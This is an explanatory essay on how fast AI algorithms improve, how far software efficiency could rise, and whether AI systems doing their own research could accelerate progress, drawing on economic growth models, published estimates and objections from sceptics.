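Here C is a model's capability, F is its training computation, k is how strongly capability responds to computation, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

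The plausible range for the annual gain runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, mainly because the calculation is exponential, so a small error in k changes the result a lot. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They had only twelve models to estimate k from.

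### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), another paper led by Anson Ho, gives the older and better-known figure of about 3-fold a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates include some of the gains from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem-solver. One of those gains came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests.

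The highest figures measure how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls, not progress at the frontier. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least training computation used to reach each of several scores on a combined index of tests. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a new model on the answers of the one it is trying to match (called distillation), while a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy.

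The catch-up figures are also noisy, with rates at individual score levels ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train with the tests in mind, but he agreed that 3-fold was too low for catching up.

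The full MIRI post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. But the newer model writes far more text before answering, which makes it more expensive to use and offsets part of the saving from training.

In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

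### Gains that need bigger computers

None of these methods identifies which inventions saved the computation. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with modern components removed and measured how much more computation they needed to do equally well. Most components cut the computation needed by less than half. Together, the components made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of network for language processing before the Transformer replaced it after 2017. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 paper's trend implies 22,000-fold.

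Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing progress appears only in large training runs. As computation F grows, the avoidable part of a network's error falls roughly as a power of F: A × F^(−p) for an LSTM and B × F^(−q) for a Transformer, where q is larger than p. The factor by which a Transformer reduces the computation needed to match an LSTM's error therefore grows in proportion to F^(1 − p/q). If p were three-quarters of q, for example, 10,000 times more computation would make that factor ten times larger.

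In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. If the trend held up to 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would save a factor of 352. Training models on more text relative to their size, a scale-dependent change called Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model, would save another factor of 3.7. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. This total is unreliable because it extends the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude, but the measurements themselves show the Transformer's advantage growing.

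If this is right, past rates of improvement are a weaker guide than they seem to what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. A company that trained a larger model every year without changing its design would appear to grow about 63% more efficient a year when measured against an LSTM. It would show no growth when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because it would only have bought more computation.

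*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same idea, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Raising A a hundredfold changes nothing by itself, but if T then grows a hundredfold too, capability rises to a million. But the paper also suggests another reading of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large computers *because* their computers kept getting larger. They might have found different ones if budgets had stood still.

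Some evidence goes against this more hopeful reading. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones took a lot of computation to develop and validate. But Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain with algorithms that depend on scale.

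### How much of the progress is better data

Better data could explain it. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them. Some of the measured "efficiency" therefore comes from training models on what the benchmarks test.

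Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Small experiments like these miss effects that appear only at scale, and these left out artificial data.

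The result is also relevant to the ceiling, because most of the collections were selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a fixed stock of text can improve it only so much. If artificial data cannot extend that stock, one of the main sources of past progress will run out, even if algorithms keep improving.

### A problem with a known floor

For some problems, mathematicians know how far an algorithm can improve. The classic example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to distinguish between them. Each comparison has two possible results, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders. Any such algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons for some lists, which is about n log₂ n − 1.44n when n is large.

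The floor for sorting a million items is 18.5 million comparisons. The crude method of comparing every pair takes 500 billion. QuickSort, which Tony Hoare published in 1961, picks an item, divides the others into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each group. It averages about 25 million comparisons, which is 20,000 times fewer than the crude method. Any later comparison sort, even one designed by an AI far more intelligent than Hoare, could save at most a quarter of QuickSort's comparisons.

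QuickSort's advantage shrinks with smaller lists. For a thousand items, it reduces the work by a factor of only about 45. The n log n floor also applies only to sorting by comparison. A program can sort a million six-digit numbers by placing them in ten piles by their last digit, gathering them up in order, and repeating this for each digit to the left. That takes six million placements and no comparisons. In the terms used earlier, n log n is therefore a paradigm limit, though every method must still look at each item at least once.

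Nobody has found a minimum of this kind for learning in general. The sorting proof works because the task is exact and its possible answers can be counted, but there is no agreed definition of what a capable AI has to learn. Theorists can prove how many examples a learner needs in narrow, well-defined problems, but the bounds that apply to a whole AI model are too loose to help. For instance, setting Hartmann's billion parameters takes at least a billion operations. Standard training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, for a total of about 10^20 operations. The true minimum could be anywhere between those two totals, which are 11 OOMs apart.

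### How Forethought reaches 12 orders of magnitude

Without a proof, Forethought uses the brain as a benchmark:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. This corresponds to a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for thirty years.
2. A future "GPT-6" would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, if it were as large a step beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.
3. If an operation in that model is as useful as one in a brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn. That leaves at least 5 OOMs of possible improvement.
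4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10 OOMs. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

A gain of 12 OOMs would cut the 10^29 FLOP to 10^17, which a single B300 chip could perform in about 22 seconds at peak speed. With a gain of only 5 OOMs, the same chip would take seven years.

The second step was a projection from March 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the name doesn't show that its training took 10^29 FLOP. If a model as capable as a person took only 10^27 FLOP to train, the gap in the third step would shrink to 3 OOMs.

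The third step also leaves out what a child is born with. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure and instincts over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10^24 FLOP includes none of that. The brain is good evidence that a system can learn with this little computation if it starts with the right design, but finding that design could take much more computation than using it.

### The total without a better brain

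The 4 to 10 OOMs in the last step come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They argue that brains have to satisfy biological constraints, that people can coordinate only through language, that human ability varies a lot, and that evolution searches blindly. These points all assume that natural selection left the brain well short of the best possible learner. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument, including its premise that whatever held brains back also holds machines back, would reject most of them.

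The evidence for these orders of magnitude is thin. Davidson says he interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and asked them to guess the size of each gain. He calls one component, a catch-all for further fundamental improvements, "especially ungrounded".

The part about data is safer, because even a perfect learner would learn more from better lessons. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study. For someone who has studied for 15,000 hours by the age of thirty, that is less than a tenth of about 175,000 waking hours. If the other hours taught nothing relevant, a better curriculum would add about one OOM. This calculation is crude, since ordinary life teaches a great deal that school doesn't, but it suggests that if the brain were already optimal, software could improve by 5 or 6 OOMs instead of 12.

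In a rough note, Forethought adds its software estimate to the limits on chips and energy from the previous section. It is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The last column of the table below leaves out everything in the fourth step, including better data.

| Sources of improvement | Forethought's total (OOMs) | Total without gains beyond the brain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
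| Software alone | 12 | 5 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 11 |
| Both, with production limited by energy on Earth | 23 | 16 |
| Both, with production limited by all the Sun's energy | 32 | 25 |

Adding the gains together assumes that one kind of gain never reduces another. It could if the most efficient learning method ran badly on the most efficient chips. With scale-dependent algorithms, the gains would instead reinforce each other, because more hardware would also make the software more efficient.

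The evolutionary argument therefore removes more than half of the OOMs available from software alone, but less than a quarter of the largest total. The 5 OOMs that remain for software are still a 100,000-fold gain, several times the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper's trend implies for 2012 to 2023. If progress continued without more computing power, that gain would take a little over ten years at 3-fold a year, or five years at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year.

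## Can AI research outrun the growing difficulty of new discoveries?

AI developers have needed a fast-growing research effort to keep up their pace of progress, because each advance uses up some of the easier ideas. AI systems that do the research themselves could keep progress accelerating, but only if each improvement to their software adds more research capacity than the next improvement needs. In economists' standard model of this process, the outcome depends on a single number, r, the returns to research. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of the threshold for accelerating progress, and the data behind them are poor.

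### How much harder research has become

The best-known evidence that discoveries are getting harder comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news story about an earlier draft, puts the annual fall in output per researcher at about 6.8%. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain the pace of Moore's law.

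Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern beyond chips, in every industry, product and firm they examined. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further studies that mostly agree. Thorstad cites a more extreme example from medicine. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s.

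The chip figures also support a more hopeful reading. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold rise in research effort was a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, even though each researcher achieved less and less. This ratio, r, matters more for an intelligence explosion than the 18-fold rise.

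### A workforce that grows with its own discoveries

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show how growing difficulty can slow AI research. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If doubling the number again takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the next doubling takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing.

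Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, a series that adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the doublings speed up if the number of papers needed rises by less than a factor of two each time and slow down if it rises by more, because the workforce doubles each time.

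The general form comes from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, who proposed it in 1995 for whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency divides a given team's pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

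While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1, and stays exponential if r is exactly 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

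### Two cases on either side of the threshold

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, about the pace Eth and Davidson estimate for AI software under human researchers. The λ of 0.6 comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, although they know of no good evidence for it. The two values of β are illustrative.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
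|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Time for 40 doublings (12 OOMs) | 7 years | 287 years |
| Gain after 7 years | about a trillion-fold | about 500-fold |

With r at 1.2, the acceleration is hard to notice at first. The second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of six, and most measures of AI progress are too rough to detect the difference. But every ten doublings take half as long as the ten before them, and the fortieth doubling takes 12 days. If nothing intervened, the formula would reach infinity after about seven and a half years, for the same reason that Chalmers's series does.

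With r at 0.8, progress slows from the start but still produces a 500-fold gain in seven years. All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if a sudden supply of AI researchers cut that from six months to one, ten doublings would take about 17 months. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r at 0.7 and no penalty for working in parallel. Starting from a one-month doubling, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing substantially. An explosion that "fizzles" in the economists' sense could therefore still change AI faster than institutions could respond.

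r also leaves open how sharply progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, the same as in the left-hand column, but they assume that thinking accounts for only half of the research input and computing power for the rest. That reduces the effect of extra AI researchers, and each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.93.

### How researchers estimate r

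Nobody needs to measure λ and β separately to estimate r. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then R^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This requires

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

and so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In words, r is the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles. Input here is cumulative, so 200 people who work for a year count as much as 100 people who work for two.

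Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this to several kinds of software. Its best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch AI converted the rating gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error above that estimate, so the data do not rule it out.

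The table adds the other estimates that Epoch AI and Eth and Davidson report.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
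| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware, longer record | about 7 |

Research returns are much higher in software and hardware than in the economy as a whole, which is some evidence that AI research has unusually high returns. The individual estimates are rough, however. The 90% range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. For vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and logic puzzles, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, or one data point per field. The estimate for algorithms in general is even rougher, because Eth and Davidson divided the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

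The data also often measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The model requires an estimate of how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, but the vision figures measure the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the Stockfish data because they are the best, but Stockfish is a chess program, which is very different from a language model.

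### Adjusting the estimate for AI

Eth and Davidson start with the computer vision figure and adjust it for two effects. Better training methods also make models more capable, which the efficiency figures mostly miss, and improvements at different stages of development multiply. They estimate r at roughly 1 to 4 for AI software today. They lower that to between 0.5 and 2 when computing power is held fixed, as it would be in an explosion driven by software alone.

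Davidson and Houlden later went through the adjustments one at a time:

1. Start with computer vision, at 1.4.
2. Double it to 2.8, because a gain in training efficiency also buys a more capable model.
3. Raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training.
4. Lower it to 3, because the computing power available for experiments stops growing.
5. Lower it to 1.7, because researchers can no longer look for easy ideas that work only on the next, larger generation of hardware.
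6. Lower it to 1.2, because progress before full automation will have used up some of the good ideas.

Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give software progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after AI takes over the research. Small changes to the listed steps would change that conclusion. For the doubling in step 2, small machine-learning experiments gave an estimate of 1.7, and studies of human productivity gave 2.5. They trusted the experiments more but settled on 2. If they had used 1.7, the final r would have been about 1.0, right at the threshold for acceleration.

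Davidson and Houlden also ran simulations in which progress suddenly speeds up when the AI researchers arrive, with a central guess of eight times the recent pace. In about 60% of the runs, software alone delivered more than three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace within one year, and in about 20% it delivered more than ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

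Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are more sceptical. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they note that the usual measure of research effort, the number of papers published in a field, misses ideas from other fields. For instance, many language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only the staff and computers at leading companies has a similar flaw, because those companies borrow ideas from universities. If university research has grown more slowly, total effort has too, and the true r is higher than the estimates.

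They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold, which makes r the ratio of their logarithms:

r = ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95

This figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which is disputed. Anson Ho's best guess, across all stages of training, is 10-fold a year. At that rate, r would be about 2.

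The main disagreement is about how much to reduce r when computing power stops growing. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Ho and Whitfill would cut it by two-thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. Using the two-thirds cut in step 4 of the list would lower Davidson and Houlden's final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5. Choosing between the two reductions requires evidence about how much AI research depends on large experiments, which better counts of papers or researchers can't provide.

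Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the model applies to an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion might multiply the research workforce by thousands within a few years. The model also counts researchers but ignores their ability. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would contribute very little to AI research.

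### Why r must fall as a ceiling nears

r cannot stay above 1 forever if software has a ceiling. At the ceiling, no amount of research can double efficiency again, so r is zero there by definition. Somewhere on the way from 1.2 to zero it has to pass 1, and from that point on progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden build this into their model by subtracting the same amount from r after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. They admit that the real decline could be faster or slower. If we apply their rule to the case with r at 1.2 and a ceiling 40 doublings away, r drops below 1 after seven doublings. The eighth doubling is the fastest, at about four and a half months, and each later one takes longer than the one before. In seven years, software goes through 16 doublings, a gain of about 65,000-fold, compared with a trillion-fold when r stayed constant. The twenty-sixth doubling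 alone takes nine years, so in practice software would stall far below the ceiling.

The height of the ceiling therefore affects the speed of progress long before software reaches it. Under this rule, if r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the available doublings. If learning can't become more efficient than the brain's, the ceiling is 5 OOMs away, and that acceleration would end after about three doublings. If r starts at 3, progress accelerates for the first two-thirds of the available doublings.

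Also, if the ceiling were low, r would already be falling towards zero as software approached it. The estimates near or above 1 are weak evidence that AI software still has a long way to go, because they average over the past decade or more and would barely reflect a recent decline.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* brings the sceptical arguments together, and Harris condenses them in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* for the Global Priorities Institute, which published the paper. Thorstad first objects that the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than any person within months or years is extraordinary, and so needs extraordinary evidence. On the EA Forum's copy of the summary, one reader answered that economic growth has been accelerating for most of human history, so further acceleration would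 not be unusual. A defender of the paper replied that history includes moves from slower to faster modes of growth, but no mode in which growth itself kept accelerating. That seems a fair point against using history as proof. A better answer to Thorstad is to defend a smaller claim, such as Byrnes's scenario, which needs only ten doublings beyond human level. In the model, these take about four years with r at 1.2, even with a ceiling.

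Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and uses Moore's law as an example. But the growth model already includes this rising difficulty as β, and progress can still accelerate. Moore's law is also a poor example for a sceptic because its r was about 5. The defender on the forum accepted that diminishing returns are not decisive and said that Thorstad presents them as only one of several reasons for doubt. On that reading, the objection still shows that r needs to be estimated, but it gives no reason to think r is low.

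The next objection is that AI progress has many components, including computing, storage and search, and the slowest could hold back the rest. Another forum reader replied that the inputs can partly replace each other. A developer who runs short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that need less. Even where one input can't replace another, progress may speed up a lot before a bottleneck limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, in one version of the economists' formula, unlimited AI labour would still make software progress about 30 times faster.

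Thorstad's fourth reason for doubt is that physical and financial constraints will slow hardware progress. Eth and Davidson reply that better software needs no new chips, which is why they assume a fixed stock of hardware. The objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion that relies on new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build however good the research is.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

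The size of those gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by measuring how much software helps AI research instead of how intelligent it is. In their model, software "doubles" when an improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies would. This is the right quantity for a feedback loop, but someone still has to estimate how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. Ho and Whitfill think the answer could raise or lower r.

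Thorstad also disputes other philosophers' arguments for an explosion. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this shows a high return at one moment in history, while a singularity needs returns to stay high as intelligence increases. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design the first computer. Both criticisms are sound. The growth model supports a more limited version of Chalmers's claim, in which r has to stay above 1 only while the acceleration lasts and researchers can at least try to measure r.

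In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort, so a growing effort would make them improve faster and faster. Thorstad points to Bloom and colleagues' finding that the effort was rising steeply all along. That refutes Bostrom's premise, but an explosion doesn't require that premise. A constant effort would have produced slower and slower doublings for any r, because each doubling needs more research than the last. An explosion depends on whether a workforce that grows with its own output grows fast enough, and with r at 5 it easily would.

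The replies show that diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion, but they don't supply the strong positive evidence that Thorstad asks for. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and adjusting for fixed computing power could cut them by a quarter or by two-thirds, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether software progress would speed up or slow down.

### What faster research can and cannot change

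More or faster researchers change when software reaches a given level. In the model with λ at 0.6, starting with a thousand times as many AI researchers makes progress about 63 times faster, if nothing else holds them up. The 16 doublings that took seven years would take about six weeks. The ceiling would still be 40 doublings above the starting point, because research effort affects only how quickly A rises.

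A new paradigm is different because it raises the ceiling. Suppose the current way of building AI allows only 10 doublings, and r again starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero. After nine doublings, r is 0.12, and the next doubling takes 21 times as long as the last. If someone then finds an approach with room for 40 doublings from the same starting point, r jumps to 0.93 and the next doubling takes only 3% longer than the last, because researchers who are no cleverer than before have easy ideas to find again.

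Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out such discoveries, as well as the chance that the present approach stops yielding improvements soon after AI takes over the research. AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for a new paradigm once progress under the old one slowed, and they could explore many more candidates than people can. But if mathematics or physics imposed the ceiling of 40 doublings on every possible program on those chips, no better paradigm would exist, and r would keep falling however many researchers were at work.

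## What still slows research when thinking is cheap?

No matter how many AI researchers there are, they will have to wait for chips to run their experiments on, and researchers in other fields will have to wait for factories and clinical trials. How much this slows research depends largely on whether better researchers can learn the same things from fewer experiments. By late 2026, AI use had probably nearly doubled the pace of at least one leading developer. That is a large gain, but much smaller than its staff's estimates of how much faster they were working.

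### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a machine speeds up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning applies to any job with several parts. If nobody can shorten a fraction f of the job, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, researchers spend 20 days waiting for training runs to finish and 80 days reading, planning, writing code and interpreting results. If AI does the 80 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.8 days and the project takes 20.8 days, a 4.8-fold speed-up. If AI is only 10 times faster than people, the speed-up is 3.6-fold. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5-fold.

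Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and that staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. A later study of the company's workplace, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the waiting stayed the same, even infinitely fast agents would finish their sessions only 1.25 times as fast. But an idle agent costs little and one employee can direct several, so less is lost to waiting than these figures suggest. By August 2026, such agents were working six times as many hours as the people directing them.

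More capable AI workers may take over some of the tasks that only people can do now, which adding more workers of the same ability would not achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into an economic model of AI research. In the model, better technology increases the amount of AI research work each chip supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Only the second effect raises Amdahl's ceiling, the greatest possible speed-up. If the human-only share of a project falls from 20% to 10%, the ceiling rises from 5-fold to 10-fold.

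### Fewer and better experiments

The usual objection to applying Amdahl's law here is that f isn't fixed. Suppose the 20 days of waiting consist of four five-day training runs, one after another. A researcher who can tell in advance that two will be uninformative can skip them and finish the project in 10.8 days, 9 times faster than the original 100. One who needs only a single run finishes in 5.8 days, or 17 times faster. Running all four at once would also take 5.8 days, but it would require four times as many chips.

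In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) say the main reason to think that extra thought can replace computing power is that researchers can select experiments more carefully and use small ones to improve the design of large ones. Sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test an idea at full scale.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether AI can choose experiments well. Its researchers found 129 moments in past work sessions when a colleague had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with what the person did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview had it 64% of the time in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127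 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude could probably have prevented some wasted experiments, but these results don't show that it chooses better than Anthropic's researchers in general.

In another project, agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

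That last result supports the sceptics. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, which suggests that small tests can also err in the other direction and make a good idea look worse than it is. In both cases, researchers have to run a large experiment to find out how good the idea is.

### Computing power for AI experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far AI companies can replace computing power with labour. They use a standard formula from economics:

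F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power for research, L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and unlimited thinking gives unlimited research effort. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling of γ^(σ/(σ−1)) × K, however large L becomes.

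That ceiling can be low or very high. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, unlimited thinking has the following effect:

| σ | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |

We need to know how strongly computing power and labour complement each other, not only that they do. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.9 rules out endless acceleration in theory, but it would hardly matter for the first few hundredfold speedup in research.

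To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily swap one for the other should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The first version of the model measures computing power directly and gives a σ of 2.58, which would make the inputs strong substitutes. The second measures how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. A more efficient algorithm doesn't increase the number of experiments, because it raises the effective computing power available for them and the scale of the best models in the same proportion. This version gives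 a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither result is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. A different constant ratio would leave σ unchanged, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both results. The second version would be distorted most, since it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments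 each company could run never changed.

The first version's headline figure is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative calculations as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ was 0.89, below the threshold of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1.

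A direct experiment would be more informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, it also suggests asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

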